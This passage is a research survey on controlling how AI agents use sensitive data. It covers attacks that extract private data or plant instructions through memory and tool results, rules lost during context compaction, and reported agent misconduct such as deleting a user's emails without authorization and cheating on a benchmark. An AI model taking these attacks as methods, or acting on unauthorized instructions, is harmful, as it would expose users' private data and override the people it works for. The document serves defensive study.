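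A change in classification is especially easy to miss. Suppose a policy requires the removal of F2 fields, and an agent proposes moving the consignee from F2 to F0. The policy's text would stay the same, but the gateway would stop removing the consignee's name. The fingerprint in an encrypted sticky policy would still match, since it covers only that text. The edit would declassify the name while appearing to correct a label. Lee and Lee therefore want classifications controlled in the same way as policies, with two people reviewing every change to a classification.

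To test this argument, they made 90 separate edits to the certificate policy and its classifications. Software computed the outcome of 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit. The requests covered different users, purposes, actions and combinations of fields. Seventy-five edits changed what the policy allowed or weakened a duty, including all six that changed only a classification. Moving a single F2 field to F0 allowed 80 requests that the policy had refused.

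The researchers then tested automatic checkers that flag risky edits for closer review. Each checker had a narrow and a broad version. The narrow version flagged edits that deleted a prohibition, for example, but not edits that made it cover fewer people. The broad version flagged any edit that might loosen a rule.

| What the checker examined | Harmful text edits missed, out of 69 | Harmful classification edits missed, out of 6 | Harmless edits flagged, out of 15 |
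|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text, narrow version | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Policy text, broad version | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Text and classifications, narrow version | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| Text and classifications, broad version | 0 | 0 | 15 |

A checker that reads only the policy's text cannot detect edits made elsewhere, so the six misses confirm the argument's logic but don't show how often such edits occur. The 33 missed text edits are more surprising, because the narrow rules sound reasonable before they are tested. Both results come from edits that the researchers designed for a single policy and tested in their own model of how policies work. They have not yet built the central register of classifications that their remedy requires.

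The experiment also ended once edits were flagged. No human reviewers took part, so it didn't test whether they would reject a harmful edit that looks like a correction. Their workload may make such edits harder to reject. In an earlier set of 380 drafts, mostly attacks, also checking for classification changes raised the share sent to human reviewers from 37% to 71%. In simulations, a central office needed one reviewer for every 20 to 138 organizations, depending mainly on how often the organizations submitted drafts.

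Letting each organization review its own drafts would help if few drafts changed a classification. At a moderate rate of drafting, three central reviewers could serve 5,000 organizations if 2% of drafts needed central review, but only 200 if 21% did. Nobody has measured what share of drafts would need it.

### Setting a limit on sub-agents

W3C's definition of a party includes agents, so an ODRL policy can name an agent as the recipient of a permission, but it can't limit what that agent may delegate. ODRL has terms for distributing an asset or granting its use to third parties, but Lee and Lee point out that these assume the asset moves to someone else. ODRL has no standard term for restricting delegation when a sub-agent works on data that never leaves its owner's system.

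Lee and Lee propose that the data's owner set a ceiling on what any sub-agent may do. The owner doesn't need to know how the other organization arranges its agents. The agent that delegates can give a sub-agent less than the ceiling allows, but never more. Their example again uses a certificate of origin:

| | Owner's ceiling | Sub-agent that checks tariff codes | Sub-agent that researches the consignee |
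|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Read fields, not the whole document | Read fields | Read fields |
| Fields | F0 only | Tariff code and origin | Consignee, which is F2 |
| Purpose | Customs clearance | Customs clearance | Customs clearance |
| Delegations from the first agent | At most one | One | One |
| Result | | Allowed | Refused |

Sub-agents also inherit every duty in the agreement. A sub-agent would identify itself with a chain of signatures leading back to the first agent and the connector that vouched for it. The policy software would count the signatures to find the number of delegations, then look up the sub-agent's permissions in the agreement. The chain would contain no permissions, unlike tokens that pass authority from one agent to the next.

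Nobody has tested the ceiling. Lee and Lee planned an experiment to measure how often it would block legitimate work but did not run it. They also note that the ceiling can't stop data from passing through messages between agents, because it controls only what a sub-agent can request from the owner's system. An agent that may read F1 fields can paste a declared value into its instructions to a sub-agent that may read only F0. Messages between agents would therefore need their own label check.

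### Credentials or agreements

The International Data Spaces Association, which promotes standards for dataspaces, proposed a rival approach in July 2026. As Lee and Lee describe it, each agent would carry a credential that specifies its authority, and a verifier would check the credential when the agent joins the exchange. An agent further down the chain would inherit the permitted purpose and level of assurance from the credential above it. The proposal covers how restrictions pass to sub-agents but, by Lee and Lee's account, not who may authorize the delegation.

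Lee and Lee prefer to keep an agent's authority in the ODRL agreement and check it at every action. They argue that a credential verifier and a policy engine could reach different decisions about the same agent, and that using only a policy engine avoids this. Checking every action also applies Park and Sandhu's idea of control during use.

The drawback is that every action has to wait for a decision. In Lee and Lee's measurements, a check added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or one second to a 50-step task. After they revoked an agreement, the first refusal came within 34 milliseconds. Reusing each decision for five seconds removed almost all the delay but let through 99 more actions after the revocation. A version that read only the agreement failed to detect the revocation during the 30-second test and approved 439 actions, because the connector records revocations in a separate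 register that this version didn't check.

Revoking an agreement also stops every agent that works under it. To cut off a single sub-agent, the organizations would have to amend the agreement, whereas a credential system might revoke only that agent's credential. Lee and Lee accept that designs that pass authority in tokens are better when an owner needs this precision or has to verify agents offline.

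These measurements don't settle the choice, because Lee and Lee did not test the association's design. They ran their own checks in separate software, because the connector has no interface through which another program can request a policy decision. The insurer's choice may depend mainly on how quickly a change must take effect. If a patient withdraws consent during an agent's task, a check at every action can stop the next tool call, while a credential checked only at the start would let the task finish.

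## Contextual integrity: whether a flow fits the setting it came from

Labels, provenance records and sticky policies can enforce "claims staff only", but they don't help the insurer decide whether that is the right rule. Contextual integrity is a theory about how to decide. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed it because the leading theories of privacy dealt poorly with public surveillance, where cameras record things that any passer-by could see. She argues that anyone who gathers or passes on information must respect the norms of the setting it belongs to. Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, argues that people have a right to have information about themselves flow appropriately, but no general right to control it or keep it from others. A hospital therefore doesn't reduce a patient's privacy by sending a report to her own doctor.

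### The five parameters

The theory's settings are areas of social life such as healthcare, education and employment, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. A setting's norms may be laws, professional codes or unwritten expectations. According to *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a complete norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement or a sale.

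For the medical report, three possible flows look like this:

| | To a claims handler | To the patient's employer | To an outside clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Hospital | Insurer | Insurer |
| Recipient | Claims handler | Employer | Treating doctor |
| Subject | The patient, as policyholder | The patient, as employee | The patient, as patient |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and treatment | Diagnosis and treatment | Diagnosis and treatment |
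| Transmission principle | In confidence, to handle this claim | At the employer's request, without the patient's consent | In confidence, for treatment, with the approver's consent |
| Fits the usual norms? | Yes | No | Yes |

Changing one or two entries can reverse the answer. If the patient asks the insurer to confirm her treatment dates to her employer, the type of information and the transmission principle both change, and the flow is probably fine.

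Purpose appears under the transmission principle because the theory has no separate parameter for it. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped formalize the theory, has argued for adding use as a parameter. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can get around limits on data sharing by buying the company that holds the data.

Contextual integrity starts with a presumption in favor of established norms. Because these norms can be unfair or out of date, the theory also includes a way to compare them with the alternative. The first step is to compare whose interests each serves, the second is to weigh ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the third is to judge which better serves the purposes of the setting. If only interests counted, an employer's wish to hire healthy workers might compete with a patient's wish for secrecy. But patients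 who fear that employers will see their records may lie to doctors or avoid them, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can count against secrecy, as when a doctor has to report an infectious disease to health officials.

### What this adds to labels

Suppose the patient works for the insurer, and Ben, who handles claims, also sits on the panel that will decide her promotion. The reader set {Ana, Ben, Cy} lets Ben read the report in both roles. Under contextual integrity, he may read it as a claims handler but not as a panel member. A label listing permitted purposes could express this rule, and contextual integrity gives the insurer a reason to adopt it.

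Contextual integrity also differs from joins in how it treats derived information. A join makes an output as restricted as its inputs, so if a fitness app may sell its users' weights and step counts to marketers, it may also sell an estimate of heart disease computed from them. Nissenbaum argues that the norms for the inputs do not automatically extend to the estimate, which may need medical confidentiality. The estimate's sensitivity may even justify tighter limits on the step counts.

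### Writing norms as logic

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, made some of these norms precise enough for software by writing them in temporal logic, which can state what must happen before or after an event. A slide deck on this work, *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, gives an example from US financial law. A bank that shares a customer's private information with an unaffiliated company must notify the customer, but may do so before or after sharing it. In simplified notation:

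send(bank, outsider, customer's data) → ◆ notify(bank, customer) ∨ ◇ notify(bank, customer)

The arrow means "requires", ◆ means "at some earlier time" and ◇ means "at some later time". The insurer's rule for the clinic could take the same form:

send(insurer, clinic, report) → ◆ approve(approver, report) ∧ ◇ delete(clinic, report)

Before the report is sent, software can check a log for the approval but not for the deletion, which comes later and is an obligation in Pretschner and colleagues' sense. The symbol ◇ also sets no deadline, so expressing a 30-day limit requires a version of the logic that measures time.

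Sample clauses from US laws on health records, finance and children's online privacy fit this form. Laws are convenient because their norms are already written. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) points out that Barth and colleagues' framework takes the norm as an input, so someone else has to supply it. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) proposed collecting people's privacy expectations and translating them into rules in Datalog, a logic language. Software can check these rules, but popular expectations may still be unfair.

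### Giving the agent less to disclose

An agent that books restaurant tables may have access to its user's allergies, Social Security number and medical history. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) showed how a party the agent deals with can exploit this by inventing circumstances that make a disclosure seem appropriate. Sharing medical history is appropriate in some settings, so the attacker only has to convince the agent that it is in one of them.

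Their defense uses two models. Let U be all the user's data, t the user's task and q the other party's question. A model M first selects the data that the task needs, and a second model A answers the question from that selection:

U_min = M(t, U)

answer = A(q, t, U_min)

M never receives the question q, so q can't influence the selection. If the other party needs more, as a doctor might, the agent can ask the user.

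The researchers tested this on 20 invented people, with 26 facts about each, and eight tasks such as a job interview or a doctor's appointment. With Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent protected 94% of private data, but a single hostile question cut that to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97%. These are old models, and the test was fairly easy in some respects. Each conversation had one question, each fact came in its own field, and software generated the answer key showing which facts suited which task. The design also doesn't protect the data it selects, so an attacker may still obtain all of it.

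Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, argue that a choice between sharing and withholding is too crude, because a task may need only a less detailed version of a fact. One of their two firewalls rewrites personal data before the user's agent reads it, turning a home address into "the Paris area" and an exact age into "adult". The other converts incoming messages into a fixed set of fields, such as price and dates. Ordinary software then checks every value and replaces names with placeholders such as "hotel_3". A request for prescription details has no matching field, so the agent never receives it.

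A language model wrote the rules for both firewalls from simulated conversations about travel, property and insurance. The rules vary with the setting. For example, allergy information passes through for travel but not for property.

These are the percentages of travel attacks that succeeded against GPT-5:

| | Attempts to extract private data | Attempts to manipulate the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No firewall | 88.5 | 55.3 |
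| Personal data rewritten | 29.3 | 30.8 |
| Incoming messages converted | 20.7 | 1.1 |
| Both | 7.8 | 3.3 |

Converting the messages protected private data better than rewriting the data did, even though the agent could still see every private detail. Many of the attacks apparently depended on persuasive wording that the conversion removed. The travel plans did not get worse, and the rules worked nearly as well for invented users who had no part in writing them. In most of the remaining privacy failures, the agent shared the right kind of fact in too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" instead of "high-risk adventure activities".

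Abdelnabi and colleagues also built their own version of AirGapAgent. Attempts to extract data succeeded 67.3% of the time against it and 5.5% of the time against the two firewalls. Their version also leaked data unrelated to the task, which AirGapAgent should withhold, in 64.6% of attempts. They had asked its filter about a broad travel task that included restaurants, activities and insurance, so it may have let through far more than the original design would.

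The firewalls have other gaps. An outside agent can put a false price in a valid field. Several vague facts can together identify a person. Separate agents can also send messages that are harmless individually but together amount to a violation no single agent can detect.

### Dividing the judgment among models

*1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) splits the work among three models. An extractor lists what happened in a meeting, a checker sorts the items into private and public, and an executor writes the summary. In the main test, people discuss a secret about a colleague along with some ordinary business, and then the colleague joins them. The summary should include the business and leave out the secret.

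The table gives the percentage of summaries with each kind of error.

| | GPT-4o leaked the secret | GPT-4o omitted public facts | Llama 3.1 70B leaked the secret | Llama 3.1 70B omitted public facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 23.0 | 12.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| One model doing all three steps in order | 2.0 | 32.5 | 3.0 | 27.5 |
| Three models, private items marked | 5.0 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
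| Three models, private items marked, no transcript for the executor | 8.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 23.5 |
| Three models, only public items passed on | 15.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 19.5 |
| Three models, only public items passed on, no transcript for the executor | 15.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 26.0 |

A single model that worked through the same steps leaked no more than the best three-model arrangement. Dividing the work mainly reduced the number of public facts that were left out. The best arrangement also depended on the model, so a company could not simply copy one from another system.

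In the last row, GPT-4o leaked 15% of the secrets even though the executor received only what the checker had passed on as public. The checker must have let those secrets through, and the executor had no way to detect the mistake. Li and colleagues note that people have to write the checker's rules by hand for each field, such as medicine or finance.

### A gate in front of the documents

Privacy Conductor uses ordinary software, not a language model, to control which documents an agent can retrieve. This software acts as a gate between the agent and the document store. Each document's label gives its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. The gate checks whether the label lists the requester's role, whether the requester is acting in the setting where that role applies, and, for personal records, whether the requester is assigned to the person the records describe. For example, a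 doctor acting as an administrator gets no patient records. The gate does not process the wording of a request, so persuasive wording has no effect.

The labels cover the five parameters unevenly. The sender is always the document store. The gate does not check the transmission principle separately, so it relies on the checks on role and assignment instead.

Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on 105 invented clinical documents and 24 requesters, and it made all 2,520 decisions as the handwritten labels required. This shows only that the software works. They then had language models write the labels instead.

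| | Correct sensitivity (%) | Correct list of roles (%) | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that varied over five labelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78 | 55 | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended thinking | 83 | 57 | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82 | 52 | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84 | 30 | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 23 | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 80 | 11 | 26 | 28 |
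| GPT-5.4-nano | 82 | 69 | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models were fairly good at recognizing what a document contained, but the text often doesn't record the decision about who should receive it. A single annotator wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable choices. The last column doesn't depend on those labels, because it compares each model with itself. A majority vote over five labelings barely helped Opus 4.8, and with Sonnet 5 it released more forbidden documents than any single labeling had.

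The researchers also asked the models to judge 214 flows from court cases about HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate model's answers matched the courts' rulings 87.8% of the time, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. The high overall score is misleading because so few of the flows were prohibited.

Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the description of each document while an accountable person approves the list of recipients. They haven't tested this, and the approach would be harder to apply to agents' own notes and summaries, which agents can produce faster than anyone can review them. The gate also controls only what the agent receives, not what it writes afterward.

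### When other agents disclose

An agent's idea of what is appropriate may also depend on what other agents do. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated 25 days of a social network with 2,533 agents, each holding private facts about an invented person. A reply leaked private facts 12.8% of the time when it followed a reply that had leaked, and 1.6% when it followed one that had not.

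Imitation may not explain all of this eightfold difference. More than 16% of posts in a community for introductions leaked something, compared with under 2% in some technical communities, so two leaks in a row may reflect the thread's subject. A model scored each post without the surrounding conversation, so it could not properly judge whether a disclosure suited its setting. Priyanshu and colleagues treat their counts as an upper bound.

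A second experiment placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the network, often with added posts in which other agents casually revealed private details. Telling the agent not to disclose anything private cut GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102.

An agent can recognize that a disclosure is inappropriate and still make it. Priyanshu and colleagues report that OpenAI models leaked in 19.95% of cases on an existing single-turn benchmark and in 45.30% on the social network. The two tests differ in too many ways to measure the gap between judgment and action precisely. Lee and Lee's experiment provides a more direct example, in which some refusals quoted the protected value. The attackers in AirGapAgent cause a different failure by making the agent misjudge whether a disclosure is appropriate.

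Training may help with both. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) used about 700 artificial examples to train models to reason about which facts are appropriate to share in a given setting. The training also substantially reduced leaks on PrivacyLens, a benchmark that scores both what agents do and what they judge to be right.

### The dispute over partial use

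Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models uses the theory's vocabulary but omits most of its content. They checked nine works, including AirGapAgent, against the theory's four main claims.

| Claim | Works that follow it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow, not secrecy | 1 |
| The norms of the setting decide what is appropriate | 0 |
| A flow has five parameters | 7 |
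| The norms themselves must pass an ethical test | 0 |

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu mainly object that researchers replace norms with something easier to obtain, such as laws, surveys or relevance to a task. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. People may object when doctors report diseases to the authorities, yet the practice serves the purposes of healthcare. AirGapAgent treats a fact as private if the task doesn't need it, which is data minimization, but under contextual integrity sharing less isn't inherently better. They add that a model's judgments can change when someone rewords a question or reorders the answer options, and that none of the nine works fully controlled for this.

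There is still a good case for using only part of the theory. Nissenbaum says that it "allows for stops along the way", so someone can accept its first claim or two without the rest. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also accept that parts of the framework can be useful for other goals, such as checking legal compliance, as long as researchers don't claim to preserve privacy as the theory defines it. AirGapAgent's developers explicitly left the full analysis of norms to later work, and their agent resisted the attack whether or not its method counts as contextual integrity.

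A case with disputed norms tests both positions. Suppose the insurer buys a fitness app and lawfully acquires its users' weights and step counts. The pricing team asks an agent to estimate each customer's risk of heart disease and adjust premiums. The insurer says it may draw conclusions from data it owns, while customers say only they and their doctors should know their risk of heart disease.

The critics are right that none of the four designs can settle this. AirGapAgent would check whether the data is relevant to the task, and it is. The firewalls would follow whatever practice appeared in their example conversations, and Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that such examples record what people did rather than what they would endorse on reflection. 1-2-3 Check would need someone to write the checker's rules. Privacy Conductor would enforce the insurer's policy exactly, although the insurer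 is a party to the dispute.

The full theory helps more, but it doesn't guarantee an answer either. Its ethical test would count against the insurer if customers stopped tracking their health for fear of higher premiums. But some people think insurance exists to share risk, while others think each customer should pay according to their own risk. Nissenbaum concedes that the purposes of a setting are often its most disputed feature. Nissenbaum (2007) describes the theory as a framework for evaluating flows, not a full definition of privacy.

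Even partial use of contextual integrity helps here, because writing out the five parameters shows that the two sides disagree about the type of information. The insurer sees step counts, while the customers see a medical prediction. The insurer can then give the prediction its own rule instead of letting it inherit the rule for step counts. A gate that blocks anything without explicit permission can hold the prediction back until someone accountable decides whether to release it. That person should probably not be the pricing manager, who might set a self-serving rule that the gate would enforce as reliably as a fair one.

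## What happens to restrictions when agents summarize

An agent can lose a rule when it summarizes, even if an accountable person chose the right one. The summary may omit a rule stated in words, such as "nothing leaves the company without approval." It may also keep some information but lose the marking that showed its source, so that a claim in an outside clinic's letter later looks like something Ana told the agent herself.

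Most experiments on these problems use instructions given to an agent, not terms attached to a document. The two overlap, because "never email this outside the company" could be either. But an instruction often applies to everything the agent does, whereas the medical report's terms apply only to facts from that report. A summary therefore has to preserve both the terms and their link to those facts. This is probably harder than preserving an instruction, but these experiments didn't measure it.

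### The effect of one compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, filled their context with ordinary work, compacted the context, and then asked for something the rule prohibited. Software checked whether the agent's tool call had the forbidden effect, such as sending an email outside the company. The experiment covered seven models, nine rules and 1,323 sessions.

No model broke a rule that was still in its full context. After a single compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. The rate was 47% when nobody had stated a rule, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. Violation rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

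The violations came from sessions in which the rule was missing from the compacted context. A judging model checked 405 compacted contexts from five of the models and found the rule in 90. None of those 90 sessions ended in a violation, while agents broke the rule in 38% of the other 315. Some of these contexts came from simulated attacks. Anyone who can place text in an agent's context can try to make the summary omit a rule.

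The models used as judges sometimes gave different answers about whether a summary had kept a rule, but Chen also tested the cause directly by editing summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. It also never broke the rule in a 5,900-token conversation that hadn't been summarized. This is some evidence that length alone wasn't the problem, though 5,900 tokens is short for an agent conversation.

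Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using company-specific rules. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of 15 sessions that had a violation.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acted | GLM acted | Claude acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Whether an agent broke the rule depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. GLM had appeared unaffected, but it broke the rule in about half of its sessions when it worked from another model's summary. The acting model also made some difference, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. A company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make violations more likely without changing the agent that is supposed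 to follow the rules.

The rule's location also mattered. A system message holds the operator's standing instructions, and some harnesses exempt it from compaction. In a smaller test with three models, rules in a preserved system message did not decay. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. The insurer could put its general rules in the system message, but the terms of a particular medical report arrive with the report, usually as a tool result, after the operator has written that message.

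Keeping the oldest turn of the conversation word for word also prevented every violation, but only because that turn contained the rule. A restriction that arrives later, with a document, wouldn't get this protection. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Violations also increased with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

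### Company rules and rules that models already follow

Chen's nine rules decayed at very different rates. The last column gives the insurer's closest restriction, where there is one.

| Rule | Rise in violations after compaction (percentage points) | Insurer's closest restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 | |
| Don't email anyone outside the company | 62 | No transfer outside the company without approval |
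| Send status reports only through the approved channel | 43 | |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 | |
| Change databases only in the approved region | 33 | |
| Don't delete production data | 14 | |
| Don't read a secret login key | 10 | |
| Don't disclose a customer's Social Security number | 0 | Claims staff only |
| Don't turn off audit logging | 0 | |

Losing the rule about Social Security numbers didn't change the models' behavior, since models usually refuse to disclose those numbers anyway. That result shouldn't reassure the insurer. A model may learn in training that such numbers are private, but it can't learn there that Ana may read a particular diagnosis and Dee may not. Most usage restrictions are similarly arbitrary, so the external email rule is a better comparison. None of the nine rules resembles a purpose limit or a 30-day deletion deadline.

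### Users' instructions in long conversations

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied side constraints, users' instructions about how to carry out a task. Prompted by a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails, they asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, they sent a scripted message telling it to continue but not authorizing deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

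The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. Two of those ended in deletions, compared with 28 (37%) of the 75 that lost it. That rate is close to Chen's 38% despite the different task and model. Restating the instruction right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Agents can evidently break a rule that is still in their context, so preserving its wording prevents only some violations.

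The same researchers built a larger test called ConPACT. They inserted 15 constraints, one at a time, into contexts of about 100,000 tokens or more and checked whether each survived compaction. On average, 17% did. That average includes two methods that don't ask a language model for a summary, which kept almost nothing, and GPT-5.4-mini, which kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the material. The researchers also assembled many of the contexts from separate conversations, which may have made an early constraint look irrelevant by the end. But results were also poor for 126 naturally written constraints from real GitHub issues, of which no method kept more than 28.6%.

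Users can improve these odds somewhat by stating a constraint late, repeating it or calling it important. Compacting earlier may also help, since retention reached about 90% on one dataset when the context was only 10,000 tokens long. The ConPACT category closest to a usage restriction, one of five, covers the information an agent may give out. When Wang and colleagues broke their results down by category, no category exceeded 36% under any method.

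### Constraints in real coding sessions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much higher retention in 44 coding sessions with real users. A model extracted 269 constraints from the users' messages, a person validated them, and a model judged that the next summary kept 81% of them. A second judge, a model from another family, put the figure at about 75%.

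Summaries lost only 6% of the constraints that described what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries tend to keep whatever the agent needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover a missing feature request by rereading its own files, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. Over a third of the 269 constraints were feature requests, which may be one reason the overall figure is so much higher than ConPACT's.

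A usage restriction seems most like an instruction to leave something alone, so the insurer's restrictions will probably be lost at a rate nearer 37% than 19%. This is an inference, because the sessions involved code rather than confidential records. Unlike these users' instructions, the insurer's restriction is stored outside the conversation, in the records system, so software can look it up again if the agent's notes still point to the original report.

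Salle and colleagues also measured how many rules are lost over repeated compactions, using a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program without copying the original. The task has three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though the summarizing prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely returns. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction.

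### Keeping rules outside the summary

The most effective remedy in these experiments was to store the rules separately. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the harness saves each rule and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It also did not make the agents overcautious. In a test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was part of an uncompacted conversation.

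Pinning requires someone or something to identify the rules first. Wang and colleagues used a small language model that reads each user message and adds any constraint to a list, which the harness then attaches to the summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of constraints and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The compliance test offered two answers, so 54% is barely better than guessing. Asking the summarizer to preserve constraints worked less well. Even with a prompt written for the purpose, it kept under 40% of them in ordinary chat conversations, compared with 90% for the separate list.

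This list covers only what users write, which is its main gap for the insurer. It would include Ana's instruction to get approval, but not the terms on the report's cover page, which reach the agent as a tool result. If the extractor also read tool results, any document could add rules, including false ones. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend extracting rules from trusted user messages before untrusted content enters the context. Document terms would then need a separate trusted route, such as metadata from the records system.

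A memory system can use the same separation. *HEAMS* (2026) describes a prototype in which a layer around the memory controls what the agent may store and share, so that the same rules work with any memory system. A model may ignore a pinned rule, but a layer like this can enforce it if it can identify which notes the rule covers.

### Information that loses its source

When an agent turns past conversations into lasting notes, a step called consolidation, it can keep a claim but drop the limits that the source placed on its use. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. For example, a user's own statement and a third party's report can both become "The user lives in Seattle." Only the user's statement should allow an agent to update the user's profile, but the two notes are identical.

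The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but it came from the user in only one of them. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models and found authority collapse in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination discarded every claim that didn't come from the user.

The count of 48 measures how widespread the problem is, not how often it happens. On average, the systems discarded 74% of the claims that lacked the user's authority, kept 8% with their limits intact, and kept 18% with more authority than they should have had. More than two-thirds of the claims they kept therefore overstated their authority. When the researchers required the systems to keep the claim in a follow-up test, the share with too much authority rose to 56%. It fell to 10% when they also asked the systems to record the source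 and any endorsement.

Zhan and colleagues next gave finished notes to agents that had to decide whether to act. These are averages over seven models:

| What accompanied the claim | Acted without authority (%) | Completed the authorized task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| A description of the source in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| A general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2 | 26.1 |
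| The strictest label of any source in the conversation | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| The correct label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The correct label and a description of the source | 2.7 | 53.9 |

Without a label, the agents acted about equally often whether or not they had authority. A description in words helped only a little. Correct labels prevented most unauthorized actions without reducing useful ones, although they worked only if the agents followed them. GPT-5.4 mini often didn't, and acted without authority in 33% of cases when given only the label.

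A model can assign labels instead of a person. In a complete test, a model did this by finding the message that supported each note. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and agents completed about 40% of authorized tasks either way. This worked because the original conversation was still available at that point. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that if consolidation removes provenance, no later stage can recover it.

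Ordinary programming mistakes can also remove a restriction. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a product that rebuilt each merged note's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers now have automated tests to check that merging preserves provenance counts. The insurer would need a similar test for reader lists and expiry dates.

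### No more authority than the least trusted source

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, studied cases in which a note makes outside content look like the user's own history. In their example, a web page tells the agent to resume a certain workflow when it sets up monitoring. The agent's note describes this as the user's workflow, and a later session follows it. They propose that each claim in a note should have no more authority than its least trusted source. If q is a claim and the sources supporting it are o₁, o₂ and so on, then

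authority(q) ≤ min{authority(o₁), authority(o₂), …}

The only exception is a form of endorsement in which a recorded event raises the claim's trust for a particular person, target and type of action. The rule applies to each claim separately, so a note can combine Ana's instruction with a clinic's bank details without making her instruction untrusted.

Their system stores six fields with every note. For a note about the clinic's bank details, they might look like this:

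| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Content | "The clinic's payments go to its new account" |
| Source | Email from the clinic |
| Trust level | External |
| History of changes | Summarized once |
| Risk labels | Payment |
| Derived from outside content? | Yes |

The model writes only the content of a note, and the platform fills in the other fields. If the model adds "confirmed by Ana" to the text, the trust level stays the same. Before a tool call, a guard finds the notes that support it and compares their trust level with the risk of the action. Outside content is enough for looking something up, but making a purchase or changing a password requires the user's confirmation.

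Xu and colleagues also tried filtering notes for signs of an untrusted source after an ordinary summarizer had written them. The filter made no difference because the summaries had already removed the signs it was meant to detect. With one small model, 87% of attacks succeeded with or without the filter, and with another, all of them did. Asking the summarizer to mention sources in the text didn't help either unless a guard also checked the stored fields. A guard without reliable source records stopped the attacks, but in most of the tests it also blocked every legitimate action.

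The complete system allowed no unauthorized high-risk actions, but that result assumes correct metadata. The test design also made the result easier to achieve, because every legitimate action came with a record of the user's confirmation, the attacks had none, and the guard based its decisions on that record. When the researchers deleted 20% of the provenance fields, the guard still stopped every attack, but only 81% of legitimate actions succeeded. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through, and understating the risk of 10% of actions let 11.2% through.

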